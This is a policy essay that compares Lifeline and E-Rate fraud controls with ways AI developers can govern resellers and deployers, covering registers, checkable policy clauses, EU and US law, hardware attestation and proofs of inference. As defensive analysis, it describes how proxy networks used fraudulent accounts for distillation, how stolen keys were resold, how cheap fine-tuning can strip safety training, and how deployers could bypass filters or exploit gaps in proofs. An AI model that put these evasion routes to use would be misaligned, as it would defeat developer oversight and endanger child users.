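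USAC gives each registered agent an ID number, so it can see who submitted which applications. It can lock out agents who have been inactive for months or whose enrolments fail unusually often. It is less clear how well USAC knows who the agents are. In February 2026 the FCC wrote that the database requires only an email address to register, but in June it wrote that agents must also give their name, address, date of birth and the last four digits of their Social Security number. If an email address is enough, a locked-out agent could register again by opening a new email account, which takes minutes.

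The larger problem was that carriers left agents out. The FCC's Office of Inspector General (FCC OIG, 2025) found that many carriers had routinely failed to register all their agents or report what those agents did. One large provider in the Affordable Connectivity Program registered nearly 10,000 agents after receiving a warning letter. Until then, USAC could not have locked out any of them because it did not know they existed. In December 2025, the Inspector General was still asking the FCC to enforce the rule.

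An AI developer could avoid this failure by making the model unusable without registration. It could require each of a reseller's customers to have its own key, and issue keys only to registered companies. A reseller could still let several customers share one key, so the developer would have to watch for keys whose traffic looks like it comes from several businesses.

The FCC proposed a similar register in June 2026 for E-Rate, the program for schools and libraries. Schools often hire consultants to prepare their applications, and some have abused the role. One in New York caused the program and the city's education department to receive more than $3.6 million in fraudulent bills. Only consulting firms have to register now, so USAC often cannot tell which person prepared an application.

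Under the proposal, every consultant would get a personal number and keep it when moving to another firm. Consultants would complete yearly anti-fraud training, certify that they follow the rules and disclose conflicts of interest. A school that used no consultant would have to file a form confirming this, because otherwise USAC could not tell whether the school had no consultant or had failed to disclose one. USAC would hold the school's other applications until it received the form.

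The FCC also wants to bar consultants from charging a percentage of the E-Rate contract or funding, because such fees reward them for getting schools to ask for more than they need. INCOMPAS, a telecom trade association, wants the FCC's definition of "consultant" to exclude resellers and dealers who work for service providers, arguing that they usually earn flat fees and that the providers already oversee them.

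Neither ban would fit AI neatly. A reseller of model access earns more when its customers use the model more, and a developer could hardly forbid that without forbidding resale. But the developer could forbid resellers from paying their salespeople per sign-up, or at least require someone who earns nothing from the sale to approve each new customer.

### Approved carriers that lend their names

A complete register of approved companies can still be misleading if an approved company lets an unapproved one operate under its name. The FCC described this happening in Lifeline in February 2026. The unapproved company offers Lifeline under an approved carrier's name and reports its customers to the carrier, which claims the subsidy for them and passes on most of the money.

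Suppose an unapproved company signs up 10,000 broadband customers this way. The approved carrier claims $92,500 a month. If it hands over 80%, the other company receives $74,000, and the carrier keeps $18,500 for the use of its name. All of the customers might be real and eligible, so they would pass the National Verifier's checks. The claims would still be improper, because Lifeline pays only for customers whom the approved carrier serves directly, and nobody has examined the company that serves these customers.

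The FCC learned of several such cases around the time the Affordable Connectivity Program ended in 2024. One likely reason is that some companies were approved only for that program. When its money ran out, they still had customers but no right to claim Lifeline subsidies for them.

These deals can be hard to tell from legitimate ones, such as when a carrier hires a marketing firm to find customers or a call centre to look after them. The FCC's description suggests checking who keeps most of the subsidy, since a marketing firm normally takes a fee and leaves most of the subsidy with the carrier. The FCC asked whether carriers should have to report marketing agreements in advance. It also asked whether it could recover money directly from the unapproved company, since it currently recovers money only from the approved carrier.

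### Resold access to AI models

An AI account can serve as a front in the same way, and one person can create thousands of them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

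Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. It said the companies got around this through proxy services, which resell access to Claude and other models without permission. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

The average is under 700 exchanges per account, which a small business could easily produce, so a developer that looked at each account separately might see nothing unusual. It would have to connect the accounts, for instance through shared payment details or internet addresses. A Lifeline carrier that lends its name is a real company with an address, and the FCC can demand its money back, but banning one of 20,000 invented customers barely affects a proxy service.

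Some resellers use genuine customers' accounts instead. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it accused of stealing customers' access keys to its Azure OpenAI service and reselling access, along with instructions for producing harmful content. Checks at sign-up would not have helped, because the keys belonged to legitimate customers.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in November 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. It found attackers using both illicitly resold model access and cheap open models. A developer that stopped resale would make those attackers' work harder, but they could still use open models.

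### What AI companies ask of their customers

The large developers already forbid most unauthorised resale. Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from reselling its services without approval, and OpenAI's bar them from buying, selling or transferring access keys. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also publish lists of the countries where they offer their APIs. These terms give a developer grounds for closing an account that breaks them, but do not help it find such accounts.

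OpenAI went further in April 2025 by requiring identity checks for organisations that want API access to its most advanced models. Someone from the organisation must show a government-issued ID, which can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Anyone who wanted 20,000 verified accounts would need thousands of IDs, even if they spread the sign-ups over a year. That makes a proxy network more expensive to run, though criminals do trade in stolen IDs. The check also identifies a person rather than a product, so OpenAI could verify a toymaker's employee without knowing that the company is putting the model in a toy.

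Cloud platforms ask customers more about how they will use a model. Amazon requires first-time users of Anthropic's models to submit a short form giving the company's name and website, its intended users and what it wants the model for. As of late 2025, Amazon granted access as soon as the customer submitted the form, so the form creates a record for later reference, but nobody has to approve the use first. Microsoft reviews riskier requests more closely. Customers must apply for permission to weaken or switch off certain content filters on the OpenAI models it hosts.

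These practices cover parts of the Lifeline procedure. OpenAI checks identity, Anthropic looks at ownership, Amazon records the intended use, and Microsoft reviews some requests before granting them. But a developer that sells through a cloud platform may not see the answers deployers give the platform, and a deployer that one company rejects can apply to another that has no record of the rejection.

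### How much to ask of small deployers

Full review of every deployer would be slow and expensive, and most deployers are harmless. ICLE warns that heavier compliance duties could drive small carriers, which serve most Lifeline subscribers on thin margins, out of the program. A two-person software firm would be even less willing to complete a six-part plan, and it could quickly switch to a competing model.

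The usual answer is to demand more from riskier deployers. Intended use is a better guide to risk than size, since a small company can sell a toy for young children. A developer might therefore ask for a full plan from anyone who sells to minors, gives medical advice, resells access or wants a filter switched off. A company that summarises its own sales reports could provide just an ID and a one-sentence description of its use.

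Dishonest applicants will look for the easiest way in. Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, because those were the routes people most often exploited to create fraudulent accounts. A developer can keep such routes open for the groups that deserve easier access if it limits how much harm one account can do, for example by capping usage until the customer provides more information. But a cap on each account would barely have slowed a network of 20,000 accounts averaging a few hundred exchanges each, so the cap has to cover all the accounts that appear to belong to the same person or company.

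A developer that starts with a light check on a deployer also has to check more thoroughly when the facts change. A firm that signed up to summarise sales reports and now receives thousands of requests about bedtime stories has probably launched a different product. The developer can ask that firm about the change without requiring every small customer to fill in a long form at sign-up.

### A model register entry

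The entry below is for an invented toymaker, assuming the developer's policy allows children's products. It is long because a talking toy belongs in the highest-risk group. A low-risk deployer might need only the first three rows, plus the product and the account number.

| Field | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Register number | 4217, permanent | Search for earlier entries with the same owners, officers or payment details |
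| Legal name and former names | Larkfield Toys Ltd, formerly Larkfield Games | Public company register |
| Owners and controllers | Founder 51%; Harbour Holdings 49%, with an option to buy the rest | Company register and shareholder agreement |
| Responsible officer | Head of product; no previous suspensions | ID, court records and the developer's own ban list |
| Product and users | Talking bear for ages 3 to 8, sold in the US and UK | Buy one, and read the shop page |
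| Model and channel | Exact model version, through a named cloud platform; account number | Ask the platform to confirm |
| Other companies involved | App contractor; US distributor; role of each | Contracts, and confirmation from each company |
| How sellers earn money | Flat monthly fee, nothing per sign-up | Contracts and payment records |
| Safety settings | Child filter on; parents cannot change the model | Configuration records and tests |
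| Data | Keeps transcripts for 30 days; no training use | Contracts and inspection |
| Approved plan | Version 2, with the date and the reviewer's name | Compare with the current product |
| Expected use | 40,000 conversations a day | Ask for an explanation if use doubles |
| Next approval | In 12 months, or before any change of owner, age group, model or reseller | Automatic reminder, and a search for news of a sale |
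| Status and history | Active; one warning, resolved | The developer's enforcement records |

The developer would have good reasons to keep much of this private. When the FCC considered publishing details of E-Rate consultants in 2010, consultants objected that a public list would expose confidential business information. One feared that people would advertise themselves as "FCC approved" just because they had a registration number. Toymakers might similarly advertise themselves as approved by the developer.

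Even so, a developer could publish each product's name, the model it is allowed to use and whether that permission is current. If OpenAI had published this for Kumma, a parent or a shop could have checked whether the bear had OpenAI's permission, but not which model it actually used.

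## Writing rules that an outsider can check

OpenAI requires companies that build on its models to "keep minors safe". A toymaker who read that might not know what to change, and a tester might not know whether the toy had passed. Lifeline once had an equally vague duty, that the fund should not pay for phones nobody uses. The FCC turned it into a numerical rule, which some carriers then tried to get around.

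### Thirty days, then fifteen

The usage rule dates from 2012 and applies to carriers that charge subscribers no monthly fee. If a subscriber does not use the service for 30 days, the carrier must send a plain-language notice giving the person 15 more days to use it. If the subscriber still does not use it, the carrier must end the service and cannot claim the subsidy. USAC was still reminding carriers of this rule in its *February 2026 Newsletter* (2026).

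The rule also defines use. Subscribers count as active if they complete a call, send a text, use data, buy extra minutes or data, answer a call from anyone other than the carrier, or tell the carrier that they want to keep the service. A carrier therefore cannot make an idle line count as active just by calling it.

Anyone with the carrier's records can apply this rule without guessing what the carrier intended. Prosecutors used it against Q Link, which they charged with claiming subsidies for customers who were not using their service as the rule required, including some who had never activated it. A charge of failing to prevent waste would have been much harder to prove.

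The rule on activation is weaker. A carrier cannot claim for a new subscriber until that person activates the service, but they can do so by "whatever means specified by the carrier". The FCC now asks whether this wording is too vague to be useful, and whether the subscriber should instead have to make a call, send a text or use some data. Even the list of uses has a gap, because a phone nobody is using can still use data when its apps update. The FCC has asked how to ensure that the records reflect a person's activity and not an app's.

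### How carriers claimed to be exempt

A carrier that "assesses and collects" a monthly fee does not have to track usage. The FCC reasoned in 2012 that people who pay for a service have a reason to cancel it when they stop using it, so tracking their usage was not worth the paperwork. That was sensible, but it made the exemption depend on billing, which the carrier designs.

The FCC has had to explain the exemption repeatedly. The FCC (2015) clarified that a carrier must both charge the fee and collect it. In 2016 it added that the carrier must bill every month and either collect the money or make a good-faith effort to collect it.

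Some carriers charged one fee a year and deducted a twelfth of it each month. If the fee was $12, the carrier would move $1 a month between its own accounts, and the subscriber would see no bill and could easily forget about the phone. The carrier could still claim $9.25 a month, or $111 over the year. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Eligible Telecommunications Carriers of Lifeline Requirements* (2024) told carriers that such a fee is not a monthly fee and that the usage rule applies.

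Other carriers turned to "digital wallets". When enrolling, the subscriber deposits money in a refundable account that the carrier largely controls, and the monthly fee comes out of that account. Excess Telecom, which helps people sign up for Lifeline service from IM Telecom, told customers on its standard plan to use their phones every 30 days, but said the monthly fee met this requirement on its "Advantage" plans. SafetyNet Wireless's terms and conditions had subscribers agree that its wallet exempted them from the rule. Subscribers have no power to decide that, and the FCC says some of these more complex plans do not meet its billing standard.

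In February 2026 the FCC proposed to end the exemption. Carriers would have to track usage on every plan and drop anyone who stopped using the service, whatever they paid. The FCC expects this to remove the reason for inventing new billing schemes, and the usage records would also make it easier to recover money. The FCC asked whether it should instead approve each new plan in advance, but worried that this might delay legitimate offers.

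A single rule will also cut off some honest customers. Someone who pays a few dollars a month for a phone kept for emergencies would lose service after 45 idle days. The National Lifeline Association, a trade group, wants the FCC to abolish the usage rule because it makes poor households choose between a free service with a usage condition and a paid one without. The FCC's proposal would instead extend the condition to the paid service. The burden seems fairly small, since replying to the carrier's notice counts as use, though people who miss the notice would still lose their service.

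AI developers can expect the same trouble with any exemption that depends on how a deployer describes its product. If only products "for children" need a child filter, a toymaker can avoid it by printing "ages 14 and up" on the box. It is safer to require the filter on every consumer product and lift it when a deployer shows why it should not apply. The maker of a writing tool for crime novelists would have a good case. It would have to apply, as Microsoft's customers do for weaker filters, but the developer could then base its decision on evidence instead of the product's label.

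### Three policy clauses, rewritten

Developers' usage policies mostly list prohibited uses. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, compares the policies of 30 developers of large general-purpose models. It notes that websites and social media platforms have long had similar policies and enforce them unevenly.

A clause is easier to enforce when it has five parts, as Lifeline's rule on phone use does. The *requirement* is what must be true of the product (the phone is used). The *evidence* is the record the deployer must keep (the carrier's usage records), and the *test* is how an outsider checks compliance (searching for any qualifying use in the past 30 days). The *tolerance* is how many failures are acceptable (none), and the *deadline for repair* is how long the deployer has to fix one (15 days).

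The table shows how one clause each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could be written so that an outsider can check it. Anthropic's usage policy requires chatbots that deal with the public to disclose that they are AI. The details added in the table are suggestions and do not come from the companies.

| | OpenAI: keep minors safe | Google: no products for minors | Anthropic: disclose that the chatbot is AI |
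|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A toy for under-13s gives no sexual content and no help in getting knives, matches or drugs. The child filter checks every reply. | Nothing in the packaging, advertising, shop category or app rating is aimed at under-18s. | The first message says that the chatbot is AI. It never claims to be human when a user sincerely asks. |
| Evidence | A log of the filter's version and result for each reply | A list of every product name and shop page, updated monthly | The opening message, the system instructions and a dated record of changes |
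| Test | Hold 600 scripted conversations of 30 turns each with toys bought from a shop | Search shops for the product and for others by the same seller | Start 100 sessions and ask in each whether the chatbot is a person |
| Tolerance | No failures | No failures | None in the first message; one wrong answer in 100 |
| Deadline for repair | 24 hours to switch off the affected feature, 14 days to fix it | 7 days to withdraw the product or change the model | 3 days |

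The 600 conversations are meant to separate bad toys from good ones. A toy that says something harmful in one conversation out of 200 has about a 5% chance of completing all 600 without saying anything harmful, compared with about 94% for a toy that does so in one out of 10,000. The conversations have to be long because the filters in the toys PIRG tested became less reliable as a conversation went on.

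Somebody still has to judge the replies. When a child asks where the bread knife is, telling the child to ask a grown-up is presumably fine, but two testers could disagree about "probably in a kitchen drawer". The developer should attach examples of passing and failing replies to the rule and have two people grade doubtful replies.

Specific rules also miss some harms. A bear that encouraged a child to keep secrets from their parents would pass the test in the first column, so the developer should keep the general clause as well. It can use the specific rule for routine checks and quick penalties, and the general clause for harms that nobody thought to list, though it should expect more argument over those.

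### Contract terms that make the tests possible

None of these tests will work if the deployer can refuse to hand over the records, or if the company that runs the product never signed the contract, so the developer needs four more contract terms.

When there is a reseller, the first rule to write is the flow-down clause, which passes the developer's terms on to the reseller's customers. "Reseller shall impose equivalent terms" is hard to check, because two lawyers can disagree about what is equivalent. A better clause gives the exact text that the reseller must copy, requires a signed copy within five working days of signing each new customer, and lets the developer enforce the terms against that customer directly. Without that right, the developer can act only against the reseller. The FCC has this difficulty with unapproved companies that use a carrier's name.

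The contract should give more than a right to audit "on reasonable notice". It should say which records the deployer keeps, in what format, for how long, and how quickly it must produce them. It should also allow covert tests without notice, since notice would make them useless. Carriers, for example, must keep proof of usage, but the FCC says that they use many different formats, and it is asking whether to require original call records. The FCC also worries that detailed usage data could reveal where subscribers go or what they read. An AI log can avoid much of this problem, because it can show that a filter ran on a reply without storing what the child said. The contract's data terms should cover what else the deployer may keep.

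The developer should list the incidents that deployers must report and count each deadline from when anyone at the deployer learns of the incident. A toymaker might have 24 hours to report sexual content sent to a child and five days to report that a filter had been off. Deployers will be reluctant to report themselves, so the developer could promise a lighter penalty for problems reported promptly. The FCC's inspector general has recommended requiring carriers to disclose allegations and evidence of fraud, and in February 2026 the FCC asked whether compliance plans should include that requirement.

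Deployers should also give notice before changing the system instructions, the filters or the model version, since a toy that passed in March may behave differently in June. The FCC does not let a carrier depart from any material term of its approved plan without permission, but people can dispute what counts as "material", so a list of the changes that require notice is clearer. The developer can check for changes to the instructions by keeping a hash of the approved version, a short code calculated from the text that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a word. In an emergency, a deployer should be able to tighten a filter first and report it afterwards.

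Developers also have to notify deployers of changes, because a new model version can break a deployer's safety settings. Wan and colleagues found that all 13 developers in their index publish a log of changes, but six, including Amazon and Meta, disclose no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. In 2024 Amazon said it would notify customers of a new version of its Titan models and give them time to move. In 2025 it said it did not publicly disclose such a protocol for their successors, the Nova models.

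### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties regardless of the contract's terms, but its vocabulary is confusing. Under the Act, a company that sells an AI product under its own name is a "provider", so a toymaker like FoloToy would be the provider of an AI system even if OpenAI trained the model. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a school that buys grading software. These organisations appear in the table as professional users.

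Most of the Act's detailed duties concern *high-risk* systems, such as those that grade exams, screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed these duties, many of which were due to start that August.

| Who | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | No banned practices, such as exploiting a child's age to manipulate the child in a way likely to cause significant harm | February 2, 2025 |
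| Developer of a general-purpose model | Give documentation to companies that build on the model | August 2, 2025; August 2, 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Company selling a chatbot product | Design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious | August 2, 2026 |
| Company selling a high-risk system | Manage risks, test, keep technical records, design for human oversight and have the system assessed before sale | December 2, 2027; August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices |
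| Professional user of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, keep logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents | The same dates as for the seller |

A talking toy is generally high-risk only if its AI counts as a regulated product or a safety part of one, and product law requires an outside body to assess it. The Act also defines a serious incident narrowly, as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law. A toy bear telling a child where to find matches would probably not qualify unless someone was hurt, so the developer's contract needs a lower threshold for reporting incidents.

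Developers must give the next company enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. It covers the tasks the model is meant for, its usage policy, the technical means of building it into a product, and the kinds of data used to train it. Many open-source models are exempt. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which spells out how to comply, gives developers 14 days to answer most requests for more information. According to Wan and colleagues, seven of the 13 developers they scored had signed the code in full, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not, though they must still comply with the Act in some other way if they offer their models in the EU.

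A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and takes on the provider's duties, if it puts its name on the system, substantially modifies it, or creates it by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A firm that turned a general chatbot into an exam grader, for example, would become the grader's provider. The original provider must then help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly prohibited high-risk use of its system, which it can do with a line in its usage policy.

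A separate test applies to companies that modify the model itself. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company generally becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few companies will reach that threshold. Williams and colleagues, writing before the guidelines, reported that the EU's AI Office expected very few downstream developers to be covered.

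The threshold is easy to calculate but has little to do with safety. If a developer used 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word. If the model has 100 billion parameters, fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than one five-hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Williams and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning undid a model's safety training, including one that emphasized how cheaply this could be done. A company could undo a model's safety training this way without becoming its provider, though it would still be responsible for any product it sold.

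### State laws in the United States

Several US states now regulate companies that deploy chatbots. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours while it continues, that they are not talking to a human. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also take measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. SB 243 also allows people harmed by a violation to sue.

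A tester can check the three-hour rule by timing a conversation, but the rule for minors depends on what the operator knows, which is harder to prove. California also exempts some voice-controlled devices, but a company that sells a talking teddy bear would have difficulty claiming the exemption, because an exempt device must not sustain a relationship with the user or produce replies likely to elicit an emotional response.

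Texas forbids companies to develop or deploy AI intended to encourage self-harm or crime, among other things. Its attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, compared with the 15 days a Lifeline subscriber gets to start using an idle phone again. Because the law requires intent, it would probably not cover a toymaker that was merely careless. Colorado passed a broader act in 2024 that imposes duties on companies that use AI in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, but legislators postponed its planned February 2026 start. Companies should check the current text before relying on a summary.

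### Should the law regulate deployers directly?

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches to companies that modify models. Governments could regulate those companies directly, make the original developers responsible for limiting the risks, or pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and clearer liability law. They do not consider companies that use a model unmodified, but most of the arguments apply to them too.

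The case for regulating downstream companies directly is that they can undo whatever the developer did. If the law binds only the developer, a regulator may have no power over the company that caused the problem. Downstream companies' duties might include testing modified models for dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents.

The main objection is that there are too many deployers, from individuals to large corporations, all over the world. Rules that a big company can absorb might put a small one out of business. Williams and colleagues reply that a law could cover only the companies most likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level. That would help, but every criterion creates an exemption, and Lifeline's usage rule shows that some companies will change their practices to qualify for one. The criterion should be something a company cannot easily change, such as who actually uses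 the product.

Another objection is that a company building on a model may not know enough about it to find the risks. This is a good reason to make developers share information, as the EU does, but a weak reason to exempt the toymaker, which can notice that its bear is talking about sex without knowing how the model was trained.

Developers are fewer and richer than deployers, and they can build in safeguards or restrict how others modify their models. But they cannot foresee every modification, and a developer liable for all of them may forbid harmless ones to protect itself. Relying on liability law alone would keep regulation narrow, but liability law mostly works after someone has been hurt, and the victim has to work out which company was at fault.

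Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance for both groups now and, whenever they regulate developers, require them to limit downstream risks. They would have governments regulate companies directly only where those companies could still raise the risk too far. That seems right for fine-tuning in general, but the case for direct rules is already stronger for children's products, because the danger comes largely from who is using the product, which the toymaker knows and the developer may not.

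### What developers disclose about enforcement

How much a government can rely on contracts depends on whether developers enforce them, and outsiders have little evidence about whether they do. Wan and colleagues scored developers on five points about their usage policies: who may use the model, for what purposes, how the developer enforces the policy, how often it does so, and how the policy varies by region. The average score was 69%, one of the highest in the index.

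All 13 developers earned the two points for saying who may use their models and for what, which raises that average. On the other three, they earned 19 of a possible 39 points. Only Anthropic earned all three. Meta earned none, so it disclosed neither how it enforces its policy nor how often. Six others, including OpenAI, earned one, so each missed at least one of the two points on enforcement.

OpenAI used to disclose more about how it enforces its policies. In 2024 it said it used reviewers and automated classifiers to find violations, and warned, suspended or banned repeat offenders. For its o3 model in 2025, Wan and colleagues found little beyond a statement that the model can refuse to generate an image if a request may break the rules. The index measures only what companies disclose, so OpenAI may enforce its policies as strictly as before.

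IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses and scored highest in the index, said they lack data from deployers about how much people use their models and for what. Developers have also become less willing to answer questions. Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), says 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

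## Keeping safety settings in place by technical means

A contract can require a deployer to leave a filter on, but the developer still has to find out whether the deployer did so. The developer can ask and hope for an honest answer, or it can remove the need to rely on the deployer's answer, much as the FCC did when it moved eligibility decisions from carriers to the National Verifier.

A hypothetical company sells a homework tutor for children aged 10 to 14. Its contract has two technical conditions. An age filter, a separate program that blocks sexual and other unsuitable content, must check every reply. The model must also receive fixed system instructions to stick to schoolwork and to direct a distressed child to a trusted adult.

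### Who runs the filter

The developer has the most control when it runs everything on its own servers. It can look up the tutor's account, add the approved instructions to each question and pass every reply through the filter. The company cannot switch off the filter, because the filter runs only on the developer's machines. The developer also sees every reply that the filter blocks. APIs usually let the deployer write the system instructions, so the developer would have to store the approved text and reject anything else.

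The company still controls what happens before the request and after the reply. It can add its own instructions to the child's message or rewrite the answer before showing it. If the filter is stricter for children, the company can report a 10-year-old as an adult. It can also send some questions through a second account that has no age filter because it was opened for summarising sales reports.

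Everyone else still has to trust the developer. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so outsiders had only OpenAI's word that the released model's safeguards worked.

If a cloud platform hosts the model, the platform can run the safety filter and may let the deployer adjust its settings. How well the filter works as a control then depends on who may change those settings. Microsoft requires customers to ask before weakening some filters, but another platform might let customers decide for themselves. The platform sees the violations but might not report them to the developer. For a children's product, the developer should ask the platform to lock the filter and report any request to unlock it.

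Some deployers run the model on machines they control, for example because a school district won't let pupils' questions leave its data centre. The developer can then ask for *attestation*, a signed statement from trusted hardware that identifies the software running on the machine. The deployer can still install different software, but the developer will find out and can withhold the model. The developer doesn't see the conversations, so it learns about blocked replies only if the approved software counts and reports them.

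A signed declaration that the settings are in place gives the least control. The deployer can change them afterwards, and nobody sees the violation until a tester or customer finds it. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, dismisses signed receipts from AI providers as statements "by the party whose cheating we want to detect". That is a little harsh, because a false declaration gives the developer clear grounds for closing an account, and an officer who has to sign may check the settings first. A declaration is probably enough for a firm that uses the model to summarise its own sales reports.

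### How attestation works

Attestation relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts. The machine's owner does not have the key, so the owner can stop the software inside but cannot read or alter it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for AI models that could work as follows for the tutor:

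1. **Measure.** When the environment starts, the hardware calculates hashes of the software it loads. The software then calculates a hash of the model's weights. For the tutor, the measurements should also cover the age filter and the system instructions.
2. **Sign.** The chip signs the measurements with a secret key that nobody can extract from it. The signature should also cover a random number that the developer has just sent. Otherwise the company could reuse a statement from last month, when the filter was on.
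3. **Compare.** The developer checks the signature against the chip maker's public key and looks for the measurements on its list of approved versions.
4. **Refuse.** If everything matches, the developer sends the model in an encrypted form that only this environment can open. If something doesn't match, it sends nothing, and the altered tutor has no model to run.

Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions makes the comparison fail, just as deleting a safety rule does, so the developer has to approve every update before the company installs it. The developer must also remove old versions from the approved list when somebody finds a security hole in them.

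The hardware measures what it loads at launch. If the approved software later fetches its instructions from a web page, the company can change the page without changing the measurement. The developer therefore has to read the software before approving it and reject any version that takes safety settings from an outside source.

Schnabl and colleagues also used the method to tie safety tests to a particular model. An auditor loads its test into the environment, the developer loads the model, and neither sees the other's material. The environment then publishes a signed record of the model, the test and the score. A user who later talks to the model can get a signed record linking the prompt and reply to that score.

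The prototype was expensive to run. It ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors because Amazon's version of the technology did not support graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected environment, $2.61 on a similar machine without the protection, and $0.12 on a GPU. Using ordinary processors instead of a GPU raised the cost almost 22-fold, and adding the protection then slightly more than doubled it.

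Newer GPUs have built-in protected modes, so attestation slows them much less. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of speed on Nvidia's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) put the loss at about 1–3% on the newer B200, but 30–40% with standard software that had not been adjusted for the protected mode. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and they did not test whether the protection holds. Average losses can also understate problems at busy times. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in protected mode, so an AI tutor that most children use at four in the afternoon might need extra machines.

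These methods all depend on the chip maker. Schnabl and colleagues list several kinds of known attack on trusted execution environments. A deployer that could fake a signature could run whatever it liked. Song adds that GPU attestation does not cover some other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

### Proving the computation itself

A *cryptographic proof of inference* (running a trained model to produce a reply) shows that a reply came from a particular set of weights, without requiring trust in the chip. The company that runs the model first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one exact set of weights. It can then produce a proof for a given reply, which a checker can verify without having the weights or running the model again.

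Checking a calculation can take less work than doing it. Running a language model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Suppose a company says it multiplied two tables, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, to get a third, C. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes a billion small multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes only 3 million. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ, as long as the company had to settle on C before it learned r. Proof systems link related checks through all the layers of a model, and some also hide the numbers.

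Producing the proof is the slow part. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Two systems from 2026 are far faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype meant to solve problems such as a routing service secretly substituting a cheaper model. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a system for open-weight models. Most of the FlashProve figures below come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

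| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
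| Time to check it | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overhead ratios are not directly comparable, because Solberg compared Sable with a purpose-built engine that can be slower than standard engines. Sable would leak a secret model's weights after roughly 20,000 proofs, so it suits auditors of open models. It only works with a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. For Qwen2.5-32B, that version produced the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time.

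At public GPU prices, a Sable proof of a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. If the tutor used an open model and handled 10,000 such requests a day, proving them all would cost $640 a day. A checker could instead ask for proofs of 100 random replies for $6.40. If the company had changed the system instructions for 5% of its replies, the sample would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of those replies. The checker should choose the replies after users have received them, and should not choose from the company's own log, since a dishonest company would leave the altered ones out.

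A valid proof may cover less of the reply than a user would expect. Solberg points out that FlashProve checks only one token by default, and that a reply still passes if someone has cut off the end. The tutoring company could delete a final sentence telling a distressed child to talk to an adult, and the proof would still be valid. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens also rules out the long conversations in which the filters in PIRG's toys weakened. Thirty questions and thirty answers of 50 tokens each come to 3,000 tokens.

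Song's design includes the hidden system instructions in the commitment, so a company that swapped them would fail the check. But with the default settings, a provider could replace almost half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% makes a proof about 6.6 times as expensive. Song chose the defaults to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, not providers that insert one harmful sentence, which saves them nothing.

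The proof systems may also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team used formal methods to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the formal protocol and the working code all match.

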